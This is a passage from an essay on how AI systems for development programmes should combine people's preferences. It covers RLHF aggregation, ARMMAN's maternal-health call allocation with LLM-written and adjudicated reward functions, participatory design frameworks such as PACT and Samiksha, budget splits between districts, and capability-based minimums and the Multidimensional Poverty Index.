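Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, ordinary training affects people's welfare exactly as if the system answered each question by picking a labeller at random and doing what that person would do. This matches the maize example at β = 1, and it gives the minority some influence. But when a few people care a great deal and most mildly prefer the opposite, the majority usually gets its way and the few lose a lot. The researchers also estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared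 chatbot answers. Under both ordinary training and maximising the plain sum of welfare, some of them did worse than if the system had chosen between answers at random. A rule that nobody's welfare may fall below a set floor removed the worst harms but lowered average welfare, mostly because protecting a small number of people greatly reduced the welfare of others.

The choice of labellers matters as much as the rule for combining their preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that a preference gains influence each time it appears in the data, so a small group loses even if its members all agree. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a model trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

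*Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study of Malaysian users, gives an example in which picking a single winner makes "1957" the target answer, although "1963" is acceptable under another reading. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Sabah and Sarawak joined it to form Malaysia in 1963, so which date seems obvious may well depend on where a person lives.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends that models learn what each user wants instead of combining preferences. This works for advice, since FarmerChat can recommend different maize to two neighbours without taking anything from either. It does not help a ministry with one budget or a charity that can make only 225 phone calls a week, because each call to one woman leaves fewer for the others.

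### Letting health workers set the objective in words

ARMMAN, a charity in Mumbai, has supplied data for the most detailed attempts to build an explicit rule for combining preferences into a development system. Its calling system gave every woman's listening the same value. Staff may want to change that, for instance to favour poorer women when the programme enters a new area, but most health workers cannot write a reward function, the code that sets how many points each woman's listening is worth.

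*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn requests into reward functions. A staff member types a request such as "prioritise low-income women", and the model writes several candidate reward functions. A simulation shows which groups would listen more under each one. The model then picks the candidate that seems to fit the request best and uses it to start another round.

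This becomes risky when the request names two groups. If a health worker asks for priority for low-income women and for older women, the language model decides how to divide the calls between them without explaining the trade-off. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the model sometimes strongly favoured one group. In other cases, it picked a candidate that harmed one of the groups although another candidate would have been better for both.

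In their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, the language model still writes the candidates (20 in total, four in each of five rounds), but a separate program called the adjudicator chooses among them. The adjudicator scores every candidate on each part of the request by simulating the calls that would follow and comparing the result with the standard system. It then combines the scores using a social welfare function that the user has selected (the sum, the product or the minimum) and returns the candidate with the highest combined score. The researchers prove that if every score is between 90% and 111% of its true value, the chosen candidate is at most 19% worse than the best one, as measured by that function.

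They tested the method on simulated groups of 2,100 women, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. Each of 12 requests named two groups by age, income or education, such as women with high income and women with little schooling. The results below are changes in listening compared with the standard system, which favours nobody.

| Who or what chooses the reward function | Two groups' gains added together | Change for the group that did less well |
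|---|---|---|
| Language model | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Adjudicator, sum | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Adjudicator, product | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Adjudicator, minimum | +11.5% | +2.1% |

When the language model chose, one of the two groups the user had asked to favour typically ended up worse off than if the user had asked for nothing. All three explicit rules avoided this. The minimum rule is meant to protect the weaker group, but it did so no better than the sum rule. This may be because the table counts only women in the most extreme bracket, such as the lowest income band. With the two most extreme brackets included, the weaker group gained 0.3% under the minimum rule and lost 1.2% under the sum rule.

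The researchers also looked at side effects on groups that the request did not mention. Favouring low-income women, for instance, can take calls away from educated women without the user noticing. They measured how far listening shifted between such groups on a scale where 0 means no change. The shift was 0.30 when the language model chose. Asking the model to avoid side effects reduced this only to 0.28 and eliminated the gains for the favoured groups. When the adjudicator treated "avoid side effects" as one more item to score, the shift fell from 0.32 to 0.10, and the favoured groups gained slightly more than before. Favouring any group still reduced total listening, by 5.4% under the adjudicator using the sum, or by 3.9% if the user also asked it to protect the total.

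These figures need a good deal of caution because the effects of the calls are synthetic. The women's ages, incomes and schooling come from ARMMAN's records, as do the estimates of how they behave without a call. But ARMMAN had made too few calls to measure their effects well, so the researchers generated the effects by formula and made them depend on age, income and education. The results therefore compare ways of choosing but do not show that any real woman would listen more. ARMMAN did not deploy the method.

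The language model was Gemini Pro, which Google has since replaced several times. In one sample output, it was asked to focus on young mothers but wrote code that rewarded listening by women who had finished between six and nine years of school. A current model would probably write better candidates and choose better among them, so the gap in the table may be smaller today.

Only part of the improvement comes from social choice theory. When a language model scored the candidates in place of the simulator, the sum rule's combined gain dropped from 21.5% to 8.7%, and the weaker group lost 6.5%. Careful scoring seems to matter at least as much as the rule for combining the scores. The adjudicator adds a stated rule that a health worker can read and change, whichever model writes the code.

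### Learning the goal from corrections

Staff can also correct the system's choices and let software work out the formula. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) began with a complaint from ARMMAN that women at low risk of complications were getting about as much priority as women at high risk. ARMMAN counts one risk point each for little schooling, low income and not owning a phone.

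In simulation, the obvious fix of writing new rewards by hand left 388 of the 597 high-risk women with no chance of ever getting a call. The researchers gave high-risk women 1 point for listening and low-risk women 0.3 points whether they listened or not, so that calling low-risk women would add no points. The system still maximized listening, so it concentrated on the high-risk women who were easiest to win back.

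The researchers' own method uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal that would explain a set of decisions. A service-call manager looks at a summary of who got calls and gives an instruction such as "move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3". The software rewrites the past ten weeks of call records as if staff had followed that instruction, choosing at random among the eligible women. It then searches for the rewards that make the rewritten records most likely. The manager sees a simulation of the consequences and can approve the change or try again. With the rewards found this way, only 7 high-risk women had no chance of a call.

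This test was also a simulation, using records of 2,127 women in Mumbai and 71 calls a week. It suggests that moving calls may not achieve much. When the manager's instruction allowed at most 30 calls a week to be moved, high-risk women got 18% more calls but listened only 0.3% more. Still, the gap between 388 women and 7 is a reason to be careful with hand-written objectives, which can specify the right people and still miss most of them.

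### A short list of policies

The Social Choice Language Model leaves the user to pick a rule, and few health workers have a view on which p to use. Kim and colleagues try to make this easier with a portfolio, a small set of policies that includes a good one for every p from 1 down to minus infinity. A portfolio has quality α if, for each p in that range, its best policy scores at least a fraction α of the highest possible score.

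In the two-district table, for example, a portfolio of irrigation alone has a quality of 0.75, because it does worst on the minimum, where it scores 3 and cash scores 4. Adding cash raises the quality to about 0.91. The portfolio then falls short only of the clinic, at high values of p, and the largest gap is 10 against 11. Adding the clinic raises the quality to 1.

The algorithm starts at a very low p, close to the minimum rule, and finds the best policy there. It then raises p while it can guarantee that this policy still reaches the fraction α. When it no longer can, it adds the best policy for the new p, and repeats this until p reaches 1. On ARMMAN's data, with 200 candidate policies from the Social Choice Language Model, one well-chosen policy reached 92.4% of the best score for every p, compared with 48% for a single policy picked at random. Two policies reached 98.2%, and seven reached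 100% to three decimal places.

This is encouraging because people who disagree about p may have little left to argue about. A clinic manager who cares about the total and a colleague who cares about the worst-off group could both accept the same policy. But the percentages are relative to those 200 candidates, and a policy unlike any of them might do better. Two policies with nearly equal scores can also favour different women, so staff still have to look at who gains under each. Kim and colleagues show them this with charts of the effect on each age and education bracket.

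### Who picks p, and who votes

In both *Balancing Act* and the portfolio study, a member of the programme's staff picks p. The "voters" in the Social Choice Language Model are the clauses of a health worker's request, such as "favour low-income women" and "favour older women", rather than the women themselves. Jain and colleagues take their goal from a service-call manager. These tools therefore combine the priorities of the people who run the programme, who may know the women well but do not have to live with the result. Verma and colleagues say that the method could easily handle requests from several users, and mathematically those users could be mothers.

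The choice of voters can matter more than the choice of p. The two-district table treats each district as one voter. If every resident votes instead, with four times as many residents in South as in North and the scores describing a typical resident, cash gets 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 on the sum, against 19 for irrigation and 17 for North's clinic. Cash also wins on the product and, as before, on the minimum, so the three rules that each picked a different option now agree. North would naturally prefer one vote per district and South one vote per resident, and choosing a value of p doesn't resolve that disagreement.

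Voters can also exaggerate. If South's residents know that the planner adds up scores, they can quadruple their scores and get cash even when districts count equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues identify rules under which nobody gains by lying, such as holding a separate majority vote on each question or following a person drawn at random. These rules work because they ignore how strongly people say they feel, so they cannot protect someone who really does have more at stake. In theory, following a random person can lose almost all the available welfare, though the loss was limited in the four sets of real preferences that the researchers examined.

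Bachmann and colleagues think that each group's weight should itself be decided democratically, perhaps by a council that takes expert advice. Somebody would still have to choose the council and its voting rule, but the proposal is an improvement. People who agree on a rule before they know which projects will come up cannot easily design it to favour the one they prefer, and the losers can at least contest a written rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that the power to set weights already exists, since a company that hires labellers for a chatbot sets them by deciding whom to hire.

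Even under a fair rule, the same people can lose year after year. If South has four times as many residents as North, its preferred option wins this year's vote and will probably win the next one. North's residents may accept that every vote counted equally and still ask why people in South should decide what gets built in North.

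## The case for letting each community set the goal

Those who would let each community set its own goal argue that each has to live with the AI system it gets, so each should choose that system's objective. On this view, people in South should have no say over what gets built in North. North picks its own outcome weights vₖ and welfare weights wᵢ in the formula for W, South picks different ones, and nobody adds the two totals together. North might then build the clinic while South hands out cash.

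### A right to choose

Part of the case is about rights rather than results. In 1986 the United Nations General Assembly declared that all peoples are entitled to take part in their own development as well as to enjoy it. Someone who believes this can accept that an outside expert would choose better and still deny that the expert has the right to choose, just as most people would deny that a wise neighbour has the right to pick someone's husband. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that if escaping poverty means giving up a traditional way of life, the people directly involved should have the chance to decide. The families with graves on the canal route would then make the decision themselves, rather than have their interests weighed in someone else's formula.

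Decolonial writers on AI support this argument with colonial history. Colonial governments took land and labour, and also decided what counted as progress. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, summarise a well-known version by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, who see the pattern continuing when companies hire hidden workers to label data, or when engineers design for disadvantaged people who have no say in the design. Their remedies include designing systems with the people affected and replacing benevolence with solidarity. A benevolent funder can give villagers exactly what they need and still make every decision for them.

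This history is a strong reason to distrust outside control, but a weaker guide to who should have the power instead. Colonial governments often ruled through local chiefs, and in south-eastern Nigeria the British appointed chiefs in places that had never had any.

Ubuntu, a family of southern African ideas about personhood, leads to a different objection. According to a common saying, a person is a person through other people. Sabelo Mhlambi argued in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) that AI has inherited a Western picture of the person as a rational individual, and that its governance should start from relationships instead. The formula for W reflects the picture he rejects, because it adds up separate gains for each person. Suppose a cash transfer makes one household richer and turns its neighbours against it. Even if nobody's income falls, on a relational view the whole village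 has lost something.

Ubuntu doesn't clearly favour local control, though. If people become who they are through others, North has obligations to South as well, and neither can set its goals without considering the other.

### What local people know, and how they change their minds

Robert Chambers, a British scholar of rural development, spent decades arguing that outsiders misunderstand poverty because they measure what is easy for them to measure. His answer was participatory rural appraisal, in which villagers map their own land, draw calendars of the year's work and hunger, score options in a grid and rank households by wealth. Chambers (1994), in *The Origins and Practice of Participatory Rural Appraisal*, contrasts this approach, in which local people share and own the information, with an earlier one in which outsiders took it away. *Participatory Rural Appraisal (PRA)* (1994) describes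 the outsider's role as "handing over the stick" and reports that villagers then prove to be much better analysts than visitors expect.

He often cited a study by the economist N. S. Jodha, who compared households in two villages in Rajasthan, India, between the 1960s and the 1980s. Jodha asked villagers how they could tell whether a family was doing better, and they gave him 38 criteria, such as wearing shoes regularly and not having to work for a patron. The 36 households whose real income per person had fallen by more than 5% were on average better off on 37 of the 38. A system that targeted falling incomes would have identified these families as in trouble.

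But local knowledge is only a reason to consult people. A planner could collect all 38 criteria, combine them in one formula and still make the decision. Chambers's case for local control also depends on his claim, in *Whose Reality Counts?* (1997), that many past errors came from domination by people with power. Power may also distort the answers people give. Kendall and Dearden (2018), in *Disentangling participatory ICT design in socioeconomic development*, warn that villagers associate visiting researchers with aid money and may try to live up to what they think the visitors expect.

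Taking part can also change what people want. Surveys and votes record existing preferences, but Sen thought open discussion helps a society form its values. He credited public debate about the drawbacks of large families with part of the fall in birth rates in Indian states such as Kerala. A man in North who has always voted for irrigation might support the clinic after hearing a neighbour describe walking there in labour. He might also change his vote because his landlord is in the room. A facilitator would find it hard to tell which had happened, and a system that records only the final vote could not.

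### From the guest list to the off switch

Participatory design means choosing a system's goal and building the system together with the people it will affect. Kendall and Dearden organise the subject around the question "who participates with whom in what and why?"

Someone has to decide who takes part. Bondi and colleagues want at least one member of every affected group, paid or otherwise compensated for their time, and would add any group the organisers had missed. They usually find partners through non-profits. Some of them helped run two workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai for non-profits, health officials, industry experts and researchers. The workshops identified needs that AI researchers alone would have missed, but the list of participants does not mention patients. Kendall and Dearden add that designers are tempted to choose communities that are easy to reach and already used to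 technology, which leaves the most marginal people further behind. Women often go unheard even within the chosen community.

In a programme like ARMMAN's phone calls to mothers, a community might be allowed to decide anything from the programme's whole purpose to its details.

| Level | What mothers could decide |
|---|---|
| Problem | Whether missed messages matter more than, say, the distance to a clinic |
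| Goal | Whether to maximise listening, healthy births or help for the poorest |
| Data | Which facts about a woman the system may use |
| Threshold | Whether 30 seconds counts as listening |
| Interface | The voice, the language and the hour of the call |

Mothers who may choose only the voice and the hour have to accept everything higher up the table. Funding is a common reason, because a grant is usually given for a problem that has already been chosen. Kendall and Dearden are open about how their own project with a farming organisation in West Bengal, India, was set up. Kendall proposed the outline before applying for his doctorate and settled it mainly with the organisation's general secretary and one team leader. He deliberately left the kind of technology open, but the project was always going to involve designing technology.

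Bondi and colleagues would rather not settle disagreements among participants by vote, because a majority might approve a polluting factory by the river while the people who live beside the site bear the harm. They prefer moderated discussion aimed at decisions everyone can reasonably accept, and they cite vTaiwan, a Taiwanese programme that used an online tool to find common ground on new laws. Discussion is a sensible way to begin, but sometimes there is no common ground. Then either nothing changes, which favours people who prefer the status quo, or the organisers decide. To stay in charge, a community needs to agree beforehand on a rule for making the decision if discussion fails.

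Finally, Bondi and colleagues would give community representatives the right to end a project, and would settle this at the start of the partnership. That right is the best test of whether a community has control or just gives advice. A ministry that hears objections and switches the system on anyway has only consulted people. Sherry Arnstein, an American planner, made the same distinction in 1969 with an eight-rung ladder of citizen participation. She put consultation in the middle, among the forms of tokenism, and citizen control at the top.

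A veto gives a village less than full control, because the village can reject a bad system but has no way to get a good one. It may also be afraid to refuse if that means losing the designers' funding. In *The devil's in the theory*, Kapoor makes a similar criticism of Chambers, arguing that his approach focuses on how facilitators and local elites behave and neglects legitimacy, justice and power. The criticism is fair, since a facilitator can let villagers lead the process while keeping control of the money.

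### PACT

Bondi and colleagues, who are computer scientists and a philosopher, turned these steps into a framework called PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies). It combines participation with the capabilities approach developed by Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something that a person has reason to value, and a functioning is what the person actually does or is. Suppose two women never visit a clinic. One lives next door to it but prefers a herbalist, while the other has no road to it. They have the same functioning but different capabilities, so an objective that counts clinic visits would treat them alike even though only the second woman needs a road.

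Under PACT, the community first decides which capabilities it wants, giving special attention to the priorities of its most vulnerable members. It also looks for opportunities that lead to others, such as learning to read, which helps a person find work and deal with officials. Community members stay involved while the designers build the system, and afterwards they judge whether it has expanded the capabilities they chose. Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten central capabilities for everyone, but Bondi and colleagues want the list to come from community consensus. They accept that seeking consensus may end a project. If designers want to stop elephant poaching and the community thinks hunting elephants is acceptable, the designers should find that out before anyone writes code.

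The two halves of PACT can conflict. Bondi and colleagues also hold that nobody should lose a basic entitlement so that others can gain, and that marginalised people's concerns must carry due weight. A community might reach a sincere consensus that rejects both principles. Anyone applying PACT would then have to overrule the community or give up the principles, so PACT already contains the beginnings of a minimum that local choice may not override.

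PACT is a set of open-ended guiding questions. Its creators avoided yes-or-no questions so that nobody could use PACT as an easy seal of approval. They did not test PACT in the field or endorse a method for measuring capabilities. It is a good guide to what a project should ask, but there is no evidence yet that projects that follow it turn out better.

### Samiksha

Samiksha, which has run at a much larger scale, tests how well language models answer everyday questions in Indian languages. Karya, an Indian organisation that offers paid data work to people on low incomes, created it with Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American group that promotes public input into AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* illustrates the need for Samiksha with a woman who tells a chatbot that her husband sometimes hits her, and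 that she wants to be safe but does not want him in jail. The chatbot correctly cites the law on domestic violence but does not start from what she asked for, and it replies in English although she wrote in a mixture of Hindi and English. Another accurate reply, informed by a helpline counsellor's experience, starts from her request and offers her a confidential number to call.

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month pilot on health. The researchers interviewed five civil-society groups about what people ask and what makes an answer good, and condensed their notes into eight topics and four scoring criteria. Fifteen paid workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and adapted 780 more from the logs of a real chatbot. In one question, a woman wanted a normal delivery after an earlier Caesarean. In another, someone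 had heard that wearing jeans at night makes women infertile. Three language models answered about half of the questions, and native speakers and two language models scored the answers. The correlation between the human and model scores was only about 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues report the full version, which covers health, law, education and finance in 11 languages. They interviewed 14 civil-society groups, and native speakers wrote 23,785 questions. The researchers tested 17 models and collected about 150,000 human assessments. The gap between the best and worst models was widest on understanding of the local context. Some models answered Bengali questions as if the user lived in Bangladesh, and recommended payment apps that Indians do not use. An expert from Nagaland, in India's far north-east, complained that models steered young people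 towards digital careers, when many there hope to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work.

The most awkward result concerns OpenAI's GPT-5, which came last of the 14 models people rated when they scored answers one at a time. Language models acting as judges put it first. The researchers treat this as a clash between human and automated judgement, and they blame GPT-5's long, jargon-heavy answers with little local advice. But the human ranking also depended on how the researchers asked, because GPT-5 came second when people compared two answers side by side. Anyone who wants to measure what a community prefers will run into the same problem, even though these models are old now and their ranking hardly matters.

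The Collective Intelligence Project says that Samiksha starts with communities and builds its criteria from their expertise. This describes the questions fairly well, but the scoring less so. One civil-society group in the pilot favoured reassuring answers even if they were slightly misleading, while another wanted complete accuracy with references. The researchers decided how to handle such conflicts. They included accuracy as a criterion in the pilot, but people without medical training struggled to judge the facts, so the researchers replaced it with whether the rater would trust the answer. The change is understandable, but a reassuring answer can now score well even if it is false.

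The researchers also wrote the scoring formula, which gives each answer 1 to 3 points for content, language, trustworthiness and local knowledge, and gives the four scores equal weight in the average. An otherwise perfect answer gets 2.5 if it shows no local understanding, and the same if it has two language problems. A spelling mistake lowers the language score as much as being hard to understand does. These weights determine how much each outcome counts, and somebody who cares mainly about local advice would choose different ones.

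The researchers chose the models and the final topics, too. One group in the pilot told them that its own chatbot had never caught on because health workers would rather ask a colleague or use Google. That is a view about the problem itself (the top row of the table for ARMMAN), and a test that compares chatbots cannot capture it. The groups received no pay for their interviews, though PACT recommends payment. Several also cautioned, "We cannot speak on behalf of users".

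If control means the power to stop a system, Samiksha offers only consultation, because no participant could keep a failing chatbot off the market. It could still support control if, for example, a state health department refused to buy any chatbot that failed a test written by the state's residents. Sri Lanka has already run a smaller version of Samiksha, and Brazil and Uganda have shown interest.

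### One budget, two districts

An AI system can give different communities different advice, but a budget they share has to be divided among them. Suppose two districts, East and West, share $1 million for their poor residents.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Poor residents | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Equal split, per poor person | $250 | $83 |
| Split by number of poor, per poor person | $125 | $125 |

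The equal split favors poor people in East, although it looks neutral because it requires no view about who is poor. It gives each of them three times as much as a poor person in West. If poor people in both places live on $300 a year and the logarithm of consumption measures welfare, a planner would choose this split only if they weighted the welfare of a poor person in East about 1.4 times as heavily as that of one in West.

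The other split treats poor people equally, but it requires counting them, and so defining who is poor. The districts may well disagree about the definition, just as Indonesian villagers' rankings of the poor differed from a survey of consumption. Suppose East decides that anyone who skips meals before the harvest is poor, and its count rises from 2,000 to 6,000. Its share goes from $250,000 to $500,000, although nobody there has become poorer. If each district writes its own definition, each has a reason to make it broad. So even if communities choose their own goals, they need a common measure for dividing the money.

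Supporters of local control could reply that the districts should negotiate. John Nash, an American mathematician, proposed in 1950 that a fair bargain maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. If both districts get nothing without a deal and each values money in proportion to the amount per poor resident, the equal split scores higher, at 250 × 83.3, or about 20,800, than the split by number of poor, at 125 × 125, or 15,625. The number of poor people does not affect the result, because changing the unit in which either side counts its gains does not change which split has the higher product. West can do better only by persuading East that need should matter, and the two would then have to agree on how to define need.

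Real negotiations often end in a mix of competing principles. Kenya's first formula for sharing national revenue among its 47 counties gave 45% weight to population, 25% to an equal share for every county, 20% to poverty, and the rest to land area and sound budgeting. In 2020 senators fought for months over a new formula and settled only after the president promised enough extra money that no county would lose, an option that a charity with a fixed budget doesn't have.

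Districts could also take turns, which helps when a project is hard to divide. But they would have to agree on how to split the turns, just as they would with money, and West could reasonably ask for three turns to East's one. Taking turns can also be wasteful. In the earlier example of North and South, funding North's favourite (a clinic) one year and South's (cash) the next gives North 13 points in total and South 6. Funding irrigation in both years would give North 14 and South 6, assuming it does as much good the second time. Families who are hungry this year also can't wait for their district's turn.

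A federated system is the best of these replies. A shared rule divides the resource, and each district decides how to use its part. If ARMMAN's 225 weekly calls were split by number of poor people, East would get 56 and West 169, and each district would choose which women to call based on its own objective. (This is different from federated learning, which trains one model on data kept in different places, usually with a single objective for everyone.) The drawback is that a call that would do little good in East cannot go to West, where it might do a lot.

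This arrangement gives supporters of local control much of what they want, but they have to give up the claim that no outside measure is necessary. The districts still need a common definition of poverty to divide the calls or the cash. They also need to decide whether East may spend its share in a way that leaves some of its own poor with nothing.

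## The case for a minimum that no community may override

Suppose East's council wants its whole share to go to families who own land, because most residents believe landless labourers have always managed on less. Supporters of a guaranteed minimum would not allow this. They say an AI system must first secure certain things for every person, including people the local majority neglects, and that communities may then choose whatever else they like. The guarantee applies to each person, so a good average for East would not satisfy it if one household went hungry.

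### What to guarantee

The fullest answer comes from the capabilities approach, which PACT also uses. It looks at people's real opportunities rather than what they own or how satisfied they feel. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, points out that a disabled person can do far less than an able-bodied person with the same income. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) applies the idea to language models, whose advice, like income, is only a means. If FarmerChat recommends a drought-tolerant maize to a woman whose husband controls the seed money, even good advice leaves her no better able to plant it.

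Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, lists ten capabilities: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and thought, emotional attachment, planning one's own life, social belonging, living with nature, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. In her view, a society is not fully just, however rich, unless it brings every citizen up to some threshold in all ten. It cannot excuse neglecting one capability by providing plenty of another. But people may decline what is guaranteed, so someone guaranteed food may still choose not to eat.

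Nussbaum wants a list of specific freedoms because "freedom" alone gives too little guidance. A landowner's freedom to keep his estate limits land reform that would free his tenants, so somebody has to decide which freedoms matter most. Asking what people would pay is a poor way to decide. She suspects that some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without a helmet and that many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. A system that learned its weights from such answers would rank riding without a helmet above voting.

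Sen refuses to fix one list of capabilities for all purposes and times. He says newly independent India could reasonably concentrate on elementary education and basic health in 1947, but internet access has since become important too. Public debate can also reveal capabilities that theorists missed, and leaving something off a permanent list permanently gives it zero weight. But Sen does not object to lists made for a particular purpose. He helped design the United Nations' Human Development Index around a very short one, and he calls Nussbaum's list extremely useful for defining minimal rights against deprivation. Nussbaum treats her list as open to revision. An engineer needs some list on the day a system launches, and both philosophers could accept one marked with its date. They would still disagree about how much authority it has before the public has discussed it.

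Human rights are another version of the minimum. Sen and Nussbaum both think that many rights are best understood as rights to capabilities. On this view, women who may legally vote but face violence if they leave home do not have an effective right to vote. Sen adds that rights cover fair treatment, which capabilities alone can miss. Women tend to outlive men when both get the same care, so a system built only to equalise people's chances of a long life would have a reason to give men more medical attention. A minimum therefore needs rules about how the system treats people, such as equal care for the same illness, as well as thresholds for what people can do.

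### Learning to want less

The main argument against leaving the minimum to people's own preferences is that some preferences are adaptive, or formed by adjusting to deprivation or lack of choice. Suppose a food programme asks an equally underfed husband and wife how much extra food they need, from 0 to 10. He says 8. She has eaten last all her life and says 2. A system that divides rations by stated need gives him four times as much. A mother who says that her son needs ten years of school and her daughter two could mislead an education programme in the same way.

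Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* describes severely malnourished women near Mahabubnagar in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently did not think of themselves as malnourished and felt no anger about their situation. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government, and did not want to return to their old way of life. A survey of their priorities before the programme might have recorded no demand for clean water.

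This is a good reason to distrust a single survey, but weaker evidence that the women's values were distorted. They had not known they were malnourished, so part of what changed was a belief about their own bodies, which better information can correct without anyone overruling them. Nussbaum also learned about their earlier feelings only after the programme. Her example of Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln, is harder to explain by ignorance. Women there did heavier work than men for less pay. Jayamma did not complain, but she thought nothing could change, which is different from preferring the lower wage.

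### Who decides that a preference is adaptive

An official who can dismiss any inconvenient answer as an adaptive preference has little reason to ask poor people what they want. Nussbaum takes this objection seriously, and phrases it as the question of who feminists are to tell "real women" what is good for them. Automation makes the objection more pressing, because a programmer could discount the answers of a million women with one line of code without meeting any of them.

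The philosopher Serene Khader has tried to keep the idea of adaptive preferences without showing contempt for people's judgement. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls a preference adaptive only if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and the person might give it up after examining it and living in better conditions. Checking the last condition requires talking to the person.

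Khader also warns outsiders against common mistakes. They may mistake a choice among bad options for what someone really wants, as an outsider might with Jayamma's wage. They may conclude that a woman who risks HIV rather than anger her husband does not value her health, when she is protecting her income and physical safety. They may also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. Khader recommends that outsiders start with only a vague idea of a good life and work out the details with the women. She admits that people who still reject flourishing after these discussions are a difficult case for her theory.

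The reviewer asks why Khader calls a preference adaptive if it is a sensible response to bad options. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it helps the case for a minimum, because if the options are the problem, a programme can improve them without judging anyone's desires. In the food example, the wife would get the same ration as her husband and could give some of it away. The programme could still be called paternalistic, since the money for her ration might have paid for a well that she and her neighbours wanted more. But that charge is much weaker when she can refuse the ration than it would be if the programme made rules about how she must live.

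### Writing the minimum into the objective

The simplest method is a constraint. The system still maximises W, but only among options that give every person i at least a floor fₖ in each guaranteed outcome k:

maximise W, subject to xᵢₖ ≥ fₖ for every i and k

Here x must measure people's final levels, because someone who is already well fed needs no extra food to meet the floor. If North and South both start at zero, the gains in the two-district table are also their final levels. A floor of 3 then rules out the clinic, which gives South only 2. Of the remaining programmes, irrigation has the higher sum, 10 compared with 8 for cash.

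| Floor for each district | Programmes that meet it | Highest sum among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Clinic, cash, irrigation | Clinic (11) |
| 3 | Cash, irrigation | Irrigation (10) |
| 4 | Cash | Cash (8) |
| 5 | None | None |

Whoever sets the floor can therefore select any of the three programmes, just as whoever picks p can when using generalised means. A floor for districts also does not protect individuals. South could average 3 while its landless families get nothing, so guaranteeing a minimum for individuals requires data on people, or at least households.

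Another method gives the floor absolute priority. The system first ranks options by how far they leave people below the floor, and uses W only to break ties. This still produces an answer when no option meets every floor, but the answer can be extreme. For example, a ministry might have to spend its entire schools budget on moving one village from 2.90 to 2.91 on a nutrition scale with a floor of 3. Sen objects to any fixed ranking in which the tiniest improvement in one capability outweighs a large change in another.

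Engineers often soften such rules with a penalty, so that the system maximises W − λ × (total shortfall), where λ sets how much each missing point lowers the score. With a floor of 3, the clinic leaves South 1 point short and scores 11 − λ, while irrigation scores 10. If λ is 0.5, the clinic still wins, and South's guarantee has no effect on the choice. A penalty can be a sensible compromise, but it still allows large enough gains elsewhere to override the minimum.

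### Counting what people lack

A system can also count deprivations. In *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, Alkire and Foster (2008) set one cutoff within each dimension to decide whether a person is deprived in it, and a second across dimensions to decide who is poor. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and Oxford researchers use this approach in the Multidimensional Poverty Index. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) weights health, education and standard of living equally, and divides each dimension's weight equally among its indicators.

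| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition, child mortality | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling, school attendance | 1/6 |
| Standard of living | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, assets | 1/18 |

People count as poor if their household's deprivations add up to at least 1/3. A household that cooks with wood, has no electricity and has a child out of school scores 1/18 + 1/18 + 3/18 = 5/18, just under the cutoff. If it also lacks clean water, it scores 6/18 and counts as poor.

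The index multiplies the share of people who are poor by their average deprivation score. If 4 people in 10 are poor and their average score is 0.5, the index is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The index rises when a poor person becomes deprived of one more thing, whereas a simple count of poor people stays the same. In a memo to Coneval, Mexico's poverty-measurement agency, Alkire and Foster (2009) gave this as one reason for preferring the index.

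UNDP uses the index to describe poverty, but it would be a risky objective for an AI system. Suppose the system connects a household scoring exactly 6/18 to the electricity grid. The household drops below the cutoff, so its entire 6/18 disappears from the index. Connecting a household of the same size that lacks everything the index measures removes only 1/18. The system would get six times as much credit for helping the better-off household. It would get no credit for putting the child in the 5/18 household back in school, although Nussbaum would count that child's education as an entitlement.

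The weights are also open to dispute. In Oxfam's *Guest Blog*, Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director, complained that the index treats a child's death as equivalent to having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and lacking basic assets such as a radio or a bike. He is right, because those three items count for 1/18 each, which adds up to the 1/6 assigned to a child's death. Alkire replied in Oxfam's *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index* that the weights are value judgements, and that Sen sees this as a strength. Open weights are easier to challenge than hidden ones, but that does not make them right. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, argue that weights should respect people's preferences as well as being explicit, and equal weights match those preferences only by chance.

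Even a well-chosen minimum can miss people if the data are crude. Nivarana's *Not poor enough for the data* describes an Indian child whose discoloured hair is a sign of protein deficiency. The child's height and weight are normal, so the index would record adequate nutrition.

### When the budget cannot meet every floor
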